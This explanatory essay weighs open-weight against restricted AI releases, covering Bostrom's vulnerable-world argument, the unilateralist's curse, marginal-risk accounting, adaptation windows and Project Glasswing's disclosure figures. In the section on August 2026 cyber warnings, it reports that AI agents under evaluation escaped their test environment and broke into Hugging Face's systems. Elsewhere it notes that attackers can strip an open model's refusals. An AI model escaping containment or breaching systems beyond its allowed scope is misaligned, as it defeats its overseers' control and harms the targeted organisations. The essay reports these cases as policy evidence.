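The assumption of independence matters much more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the weapon does not work for anyone, and a 50% chance that it works and each actor's p is 0.0002, which leaves the average p unchanged. With 1,000 actors the yearly risk hardly changes, at 9.1%, but with 100,000 it is 50% instead of almost 100%. Attackers may also imitate each other, as Bostrom expects they would after a first attack. For the same average p, imitation concentrates attacks in fewer years, so more years pass without any and the remaining years have more of them.

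The values of p and n will also change over time. If 1,000 actors keep the capability for ten years, the risk is 63%, but if somebody finds a complete defence after three years, it falls to 26%. Growth in the number of actors raises the risk. Sotos calculates that growth of 1% a year would shorten an expected survival time of 600 years to about 190.

A defence that stops 99% of otherwise successful attacks reduces the yearly risk from 100,000 actors to 9.5%, the same as for 1,000 actors without the defence. Sotos treats defence as reducing the number of actors who can still do the damage. He doubts that defending against disease would be easy, since health authorities would have to detect the outbreak, identify the agent, develop a remedy and perhaps make billions of doses before the infection took hold. A defence can also fail against many attackers at once if one of them finds a way round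 it and tells the others.

With these changes, the near-certainty for 100,000 actors no longer holds, but a weaker result does. Whether or not the actors are independent, the total risk is at least as high as the risk from the most dangerous actor and no higher than the sum of the risks from each. Adding an actor cannot reduce the total risk if the defences and the other actors' behaviour stay the same. Advocates of wide access dispute that condition, because many of the new actors would be defenders.

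By the same formula, however, restrictions that many people can evade may achieve very little against the most dangerous capabilities. With the table's value of p, cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 reduces the yearly risk almost tenfold, but cutting it from a million to 100,000 leaves a catastrophe practically certain.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Developers with good intentions can still release a dangerous model. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants to do good and any member can act alone. Each member estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one member overestimates its value enough to judge it beneficial.

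The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that one developer misjudges a harmful release as beneficial. Suppose the true value of the release is −1 and the developers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer gets it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases the harmful model is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten, even though no individual developer is biased.

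One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

AI developers have made different decisions about similar capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting software flaws. Z.AI planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only about two weeks after launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, the others' restrictions can no longer keep that level of capability from the public. This does not prove that Z.AI was wrong, and all three companies have commercial motives that the mathematical model leaves out. They also read each other's test results, so their errors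 are not fully independent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, accept a majority vote, or require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of their model, each of two developers should release only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is more than 1. Biologists acted collectively in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety at a conference in Asilomar the following year. An international ban on releasing certain model weights would similarly take the decision away from the most optimistic company.

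*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss one such case, in which Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness was useful. Neither side has counted the cases. Bostrom and colleagues' theory also covers the opposite danger, that if every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. A rule that required every government to approve a release would therefore block many good releases.

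### Releases that nobody can recall

A mistaken release of weights is worse than most mistakes because the developer cannot correct it. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 50. Releasing today has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If a year of testing would show which outcome to expect, and the delay reduced the benefit from 10 to 9, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the developer would release the model only if it proved safe. The advantage of waiting disappears if the tests reveal nothing, or if another developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

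Cyber security made the problem urgent in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Ten days later its president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender's Window*. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had recently escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems by combining previously unknown software flaws with leaked passwords. Brockman expected ordinary attackers to have similar abilities within months.

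Earlier that year, OpenAI had started giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. Brockman warned that open-weight models were only a few months behind. He thought another such model, due at the end of August, was likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that his link led to GLM-5.3.

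Z.AI's own tests gave him some support. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July, however, American and British government institutes had tested another leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It failed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of them, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. That result is less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher than Kimi K3 in Z.AI's tests.

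Brockman's company, OpenAI, competes with open-weight developers, and his post recommends its security products. But *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* describes an open letter in which AI developers, cloud providers, telecoms firms and financial companies also warned that the time to strengthen defences was limited. Brockman urged organisations to use AI to repair their systems quickly, and did not ask governments to ban open weights. He thought AI might eventually give defenders a fundamental advantage. His warning therefore supports a delay better than it supports a permanent restriction.

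### Surveillance, motives and missing probabilities

People often reject Bostrom's argument because of his remedy for easy mass destruction. To stop everyone in the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such destruction if they could, a state would have to notice anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software would monitor the recordings, and officers could send the police if they saw something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. It would also give a bad government almost total control, and if that government ruled the whole world, it might never fall.

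Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and leaves open whether the benefits outweigh them. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the recordings. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might be less oppressive than one a frightened government put together after an attack. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

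For AI, the better reply is that much milder measures are available. Bostrom himself would begin with steps such as having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis, instead of letting anyone buy the machines. Offering an AI model through a monitored interface works the same way. Licensing chips and checking customers intrude far less on private life than making everyone wear a camera. But these measures work only while dangerous models are hard to copy or expensive to run. Once such a model runs on an ordinary computer and its weights are public, the authorities would have to watch people at home to prevent its use. Governments can avoid having to choose between that surveillance and uncontrolled use only if they use the time gained by early restrictions to build defences.

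In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei responds to the objection that hardly anyone wants to kill on a massive scale. He describes most lone attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and thinks the unskilled ones could gain most from AI that made mass killing easier. He doubts that anyone would attack as soon as it became possible, but he worries about the risk added up over millions of people and several years.

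Aum Shinrikyo shows that the motive for mass killing exists. With limited expertise, the cult made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. One case does not show how common the motive is. If a million people have the capability and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one attack is 0.1%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the risk is 63%. Nobody has measured this chance well enough to choose between these figures. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people with such motives might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because a sufficiently destructive weapon needs only one willing user.

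Bostrom also gives no probability that the urn contains a black ball. He calls the question open and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. Humanity's long run of white and grey balls is some evidence that black ones are rare, though it is weaker evidence about technologies unlike any that came before. If the possibility of disaster were enough to justify stopping research, almost all research would have to stop, including work on vaccines and secure software. Bostrom rejects a general halt, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe.

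Developers and governments can decide whether to restrict a particular model without knowing what dangerous technologies might be invented later. They can test whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and compare the result with existing defences. The case for restriction is much stronger when such tests find a specific danger than when it rests only on what a future model might do.

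## The case for widening access

Advocates of wide access expect defences to improve as more people get a powerful model, because far more of the new users would protect computer systems or test models for faults than would attack anyone. They also doubt that restrictions keep capable models from determined attackers. If they are right on both points, restrictions take useful tools away from hospitals, small companies and researchers while leaving criminals about as well equipped as before.

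### When attackers and defenders have the same model

An attacker can use a frontier model to find a flaw in a program and break in, but the company that wrote the program can use the same model to find the flaw before it sells the software. The security specialist Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that the important question is who adopts these abilities, and how fast.

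Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage. They far outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the systems that attackers want to enter. They may also gain more from the same tool. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so AI adds less to its abilities. Defenders are losing now, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. Saxe adds that AI has been good at deceiving people for a few years but hasn't transformed what attackers do.

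In the earlier example with ten attackers, a new model raised expected harm from $10 million a year to $30 million. If the same model lets defenders prevent 70% of the damage, expected harm falls to $9 million, less than before the model existed. In this example, access makes people safer only if defenders prevent more than two-thirds of the damage. More defenders help only if they raise that fraction, and an attacker needs just one flaw the defenders missed.

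Saxe wants organisations to use AI to fix old weaknesses, such as out-of-date software, accounts without two-factor authentication and staff with more access than they need. Most of these fixes were possible before AI, so a better model helps only where somebody then carries them out.

He would make the strongest closed models widely available for security work, with their developers watching for abuse. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models whose developers can log their activity and block them. Some attackers still use these models, and Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, though a company can report only the misuse it detects.

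Saxe makes clear that open weights are a harder case for his argument. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he writes that until Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, attackers had to either use a closed model and risk exposing their methods and targets to its developer, or do without the best AI agents. They no longer face that choice, because a gang can remove GLM-5.2's refusals and run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Saxe expects criminals to start selling each other access to such models.

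Saxe still wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He reasons that if they leave that market to Chinese developers, businesses will let Chinese models run commands on their servers. He asks readers to imagine that models under the Chinese government's indirect control did 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies. He considers this danger much greater than the help that American open weights would give attackers, but he doesn't quantify either.

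He also thinks that stopping the spread would take more cooperation than the United States and China can manage. Open-weight developers are already close behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier in cyber abilities by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Blocking distillation might not widen the gap much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

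The argument that attackers will get the tools anyway is stronger when one developer withholds a model than when all of them do. A withheld model has a free substitute only because another developer published one. If every leading developer held back, the substitute would arrive later, once training costs had fallen enough for someone else to build it. Much of Saxe's case against restriction therefore depends on his judgement that the two countries will not agree.

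In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mostly on who uses it. He would still have models refuse some requests, such as those for detailed instructions for hurting people, but would put more effort into making sure that people use models responsibly. The comparison works much less well for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic than for tools that harm one victim at a time, because punishing that person afterwards would not undo the deaths.

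### What people can do with the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine it without the developer's permission. They can check the developer's claims and look for security flaws with the same tools an attacker would use. Ng says that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny. In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations likewise argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and they point to the success of open-source software, which many people inspect and improve.

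The comparison with software is only partly right. A programmer who finds a fault in open-source code can read the faulty line and rewrite it, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in this way. A person who finds a fault in a model can therefore often demonstrate it without knowing how to remove it. Bengio and colleagues agree that a larger pool of testers is more likely to find harmful flaws, though not guaranteed to.

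Some safety researchers study what happens inside a model while it works, which requires reading internal values that a public interface does not show. When closed developers retire old models, nobody can repeat experiments on them. Closed developers' filters can also block research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of researchers who simulated human behaviour, including abusive language that most closed models would have suppressed.

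Some research requires more than a model's weights. Tracing a bias to its source, for example, also takes the training data, which few developers publish. One option Tse and colleagues suggest for riskier models is to give the weights only to vetted researchers. That would preserve much of the research, but the developer would choose who examined its work.

For most users, the benefits of open-weight models are practical. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. A company can adapt one to legal drafting, or to a language that large developers neglect, and use a cheap specialised model for routine work instead of paying for a frontier model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, closed models refused to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

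A downloaded model also keeps working if its supplier, or its supplier's government, cuts customers off. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and every customer lost both models. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), Z.ai's Jie Tang responded a day later that frontier intelligence should not be a privilege that a few monopolise and can revoke at any moment, and committed Z.ai to "radical openness". Users of open weights still need chips, however, and depend on Z.ai or another developer for the next version.

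The signatories of the open letter warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected huge numbers of computers because so many used the same kinds of processor. They expect open models to be more varied because users can customise them. But Tse and colleagues note that the many applications built on the same few open models inherit the same flaws, and nobody can send a correction to all of them.

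Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat AI as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. Published weights fit this definition, although the chips needed to run them do not. This also means that nobody can keep the weights from criminals. Seger's support has limits, and in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* she discusses when the risks of publishing a frontier model's weights might outweigh the benefits.

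### Working out what a release adds

Whether these benefits justify publishing a particular model depends partly on its marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing it adds. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing this risk, one threat at a time, and they worked through two examples in early 2024.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
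|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat: who would do what, and how? | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Online platforms take down known images |
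| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of a specific person; several known cases of harm |
| 5. Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
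| Conclusion | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

The order matters because an analyst who starts at the fourth step can mistake an old danger for a new one. For example, a model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it just as well.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven studies of misuse, each about a different threat, and found that only one had completed all six steps. The four on cyber attacks, disinformation, biological weapons and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim) gave no evidence of added risk. The incomplete studies could not show how much open models had added to the threats, though this did not prove that the threats were small.

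According to Stanford HAI, an MIT study of what people could learn about biological weapons from language models did not compare the models with the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. Both studies date from early 2024 and tested far weaker models than today's.

Murray and colleagues estimated the risk of cyber attacks with no significant use of AI and with every attacker making full use of it. This comparison shows the effect of AI as a whole, but not the effect of a single open release. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

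The low rating for software flaws is now out of date. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, so attackers could already get similar help from a closed model. Much of what GLM-5.2 added was that attackers could use this help without a developer watching, as Saxe feared.

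The framework alone cannot settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh benefits against risks, count what people lose if the developer withholds the model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that small additions accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues argue. If each new open-weight model raises the expected harm from some kind of misuse by 3% above the level its predecessor left, then after twenty releases the expected harm is 81% higher than at the start (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81).

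A 3% rise is also very hard to detect. If 10% of people succeed at a test task with the old models and 10.3% succeed with the new one, researchers would need about 159,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They would need fewer than 300 per group to detect the whole rise, from 10% to about 18%.

The calculation assumes each release goes beyond all earlier ones. If twenty developers publish equally capable models, the first adds risk and the others may add very little. The effect of a percentage increase also depends on the starting risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An 81% rise turns a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster into 1.8 in a million, but a 1% chance into 1.8%.

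Closed developers' safety standards can also change with what their competitors release. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks consider risk relative to competitors' models. If a rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards, such a company might weaken its own, and others might then do the same.

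One reply is to keep measuring added risk, but from a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a moving one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In its example, the twentieth developer would report an 81% rise in risk against the fixed baseline and a 3% rise against the moving one.

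Measuring against a fixed baseline shows how the harm accumulates, but not which developer should stop. Refusing the twentieth release would still leave the harm 75% above its starting level, because nobody can withdraw the first nineteen. Developers would have to accept a limit in advance. A limit of 50% would allow the first thirteen releases but not the fourteenth. The fourteenth developer would then be blocked because of harm that thirteen others had created, and would lose business to any rival that ignored the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI companies, raises this problem of rivals with looser safeguards.

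Advocates of open models also want to count the benefits, which change the calculation most when they include better defences. If each release adds 3% to the harm but helps defenders cut it by 2%, the harm rises by 21% after twenty releases instead of 81%. If defenders cut it by 3% each time, the harm falls slightly. A difference of one percentage point per release determines whether the harm grows, and a study of a single release would probably miss it.

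If a twentieth open-weight model adds only 3% to the risk because people can already do nearly the same things with the other nineteen, it probably adds little to their privacy or savings either. A developer should therefore compare the model's added benefit with its added risk, or the total benefits of open weights with the total risks. It is not fair to compare the total benefits with only the small risk that one more model adds.

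AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They would restrict a model only if its proven risks were unacceptable when weighed against its benefits and less burdensome remedies would not work. This rule is sensible for harms that appear gradually and that people can repair, but nobody can recall published weights, and a disaster may be the first proof of a serious danger.

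Z.ai accepts the accumulation objection in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold for new ones. They also recommend lighter tests for models well below the level of the best closed models. Lighter tests bring back part of the problem, because a given level of ability falls further behind the best closed models each year without becoming less dangerous.

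### Commercial interests on both sides

Many of the companies in this debate would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, and cheap alternatives could reduce their profits just as both prepare to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concludes that a company's business model can help predict its position.

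Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models. Ng accuses some people who warn about AI safety of stoking fear to obtain rules that would hold back competitors. He made a similar charge in an earlier statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

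Business model does not fully explain which side a company takes. The letter's first 25 signatories included Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which build or host open models, but Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days. Anthropic did not sign. Signing did not oblige anyone to publish a model. Customers have an interest too. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) notes that nearly 200 startups had made the same plea to the White House a day earlier.

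Researchers can have similar ties. Kapoor's co-authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face. When Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyber attacks, it was criticising a competitor's product.

Z.ai's openness also serves its business. Uren quotes its product director, Zixuan Li, who said in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. Li also hoped to build acceptance abroad. A company's decisions are more convincing when they go against its own interests. Two months after promising radical openness, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was skilled at exploiting software flaws. The delay of about two weeks probably did little harm to its business, but Z.ai goes further in its framework with Concordia AI, under which it would suspend the release of any model that crossed certain red lines.

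## The case for restricting access only long enough to prepare

Z.ai's delay gave other people two weeks to prepare for GLM-5.3's abilities, though it could not keep those abilities from spreading. Supporters of temporary restriction think a delay is the most anyone can achieve against a capability that keeps getting cheaper. They would use the time to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

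### Why a lasting barrier fails

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with advocates of restricting access that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep models that could enable such attacks from spreading.

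Toner's reason is the access effect. She writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. A government can watch the few developers with clusters large enough to advance the frontier, but it can't watch everyone who can afford last year's capabilities.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She expects the same to happen with AI, so she considers lasting non-proliferation both ineffective and a threat to freedom.

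She still thinks export controls on chips are useful, because they can limit how many countries or companies build frontier-sized clusters. Her argument covers only misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread of advanced AI permanently, although they also describe non-proliferation as a way to gain time. She suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation would be content to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view.

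Her "adaptation buffer" begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Limited restrictions can delay that wide availability, and better testing can help people foresee the capability sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do so.

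### Preparing for a capability that will spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues describe what people could do with the time gained by restricting access. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare it to climate policy, where adjusting to the warming that still happens is a separate task from cutting emissions.

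They trace harm through five stages. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Restrictions and safeguards act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. The table uses two of their examples.

| Kind of measure | What it does | Fraudulent messages to a company's staff | Attack on a power grid |
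|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Hide staff names and contact details | Cooperate across borders to find and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Keeps the attempt from succeeding | Train staff and flag suspicious messages | Find and fix software flaws first |
| Remedy | Limits the damage once an attempt succeeds | Plant misleading documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid |

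In the formula for expected harm, avoidance lowers a, the number of attempts, while defence and remedy raise r, the share of the damage that defences prevent. These measures do not change N, the number of people with access, and many of the measures do not involve AI. For biological attacks, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, though she offers these only as a sketch because she is not a biosecurity specialist.

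Bernardi and colleagues describe preparation as a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it worked, and reassess the remaining risk. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. In one early example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to strengthen infrastructure because they expected wider use of AI tools that find software flaws.

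### How much restriction to accept in the meantime

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want society to prepare, but they are warier of restriction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) presents resilience as their main answer to catastrophic risks. The measures they propose range from protecting democratic institutions to building the technical skills that defenders need, according to a summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (Austin ML Journal Club, 2025).

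In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they would demand.

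Proponents of temporary restrictions cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Their other precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that 15-year-olds once took down leading shopping sites and search engines. The comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview could turn many of the flaws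 it found into working attacks without human help.

These writers agree more about temporary delay than the titles of their work suggest. Toner supports the current practice, in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages, and treat adaptation as a supplement to restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. But they oppose licences for new models and bans on open weights, because they expect governments to demand tighter controls with each advance.

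All of them could therefore accept a company's decision to delay its own model. A rival that refuses to wait is a harder case, because Toner's "limited, targeted" restrictions leave open how far a government should go to stop it.

### What a few months can achieve

Suppose a new model can break into a common type of computer system, and organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. The share still exposed after t months is

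E(t) = (1/2)^(t/2)

A six-month window leaves 12.5% of the systems exposed, while a two-month window leaves 50%. The share left exposed depends as much on how fast people make repairs as on how long the window lasts.

| Length of window | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every two months | Half fixed every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 73% exposed | 85% exposed | 92% exposed |
| Two months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
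| Six months | 1.6% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Twelve months | 0.02% | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Doubling the speed of repair has the same effect as doubling the window, so a government that cannot delay a rival's model can still pay for faster repairs. Starting late leaves more systems exposed. If organisations spend the first four months of a six-month window deciding what to do, half of the systems are still exposed when it ends.

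Some systems have nobody to update them. If these make up a fifth of the total, and organisations fix the others at the two-month rate, 30% of all systems remain exposed after six months, and even an indefinite window would not bring the figure below 20%. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. Even a few exposed systems can matter a great deal. A gang that picks targets at random loses most of them as repairs proceed, but an attacker who wants to shut down one city's water may need only one unrepaired system.

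Toner acknowledges that a window may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the window even if no new model were released. If AI advanced so fast that several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she would be pessimistic about humanity's chances. She still expects using the available time well to help more than trying to close off access.

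### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this approach on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

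By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. Repairs went more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, and they had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

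Anthropic counts these reports on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
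| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In just over five months, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers fixed 532 more, so the backlog roughly tripled. The steady halving in the example was therefore much too optimistic for this software. The growing backlog doesn't mean the software became more dangerous, because the flaws were there before anyone reported them. Some of the backlog may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. On the other hand, a published fix protects nobody until users install it.

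*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to how Anthropic keeps its records. The lower figure covers flaws that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed. The higher figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

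Those private repairs may be the larger part of the result. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, fewer than half of whom said how many flaws they had fixed. Companies can probably repair their own code faster than volunteers can. Businesses using a separate Anthropic service, which ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

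The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusted the early results, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details too early would help attackers, and it posts digital fingerprints of its findings so that others can check them later. Any adaptation window for software has this problem because the secrecy that protects unrepaired systems also keeps outsiders from judging how well the repairs are going.

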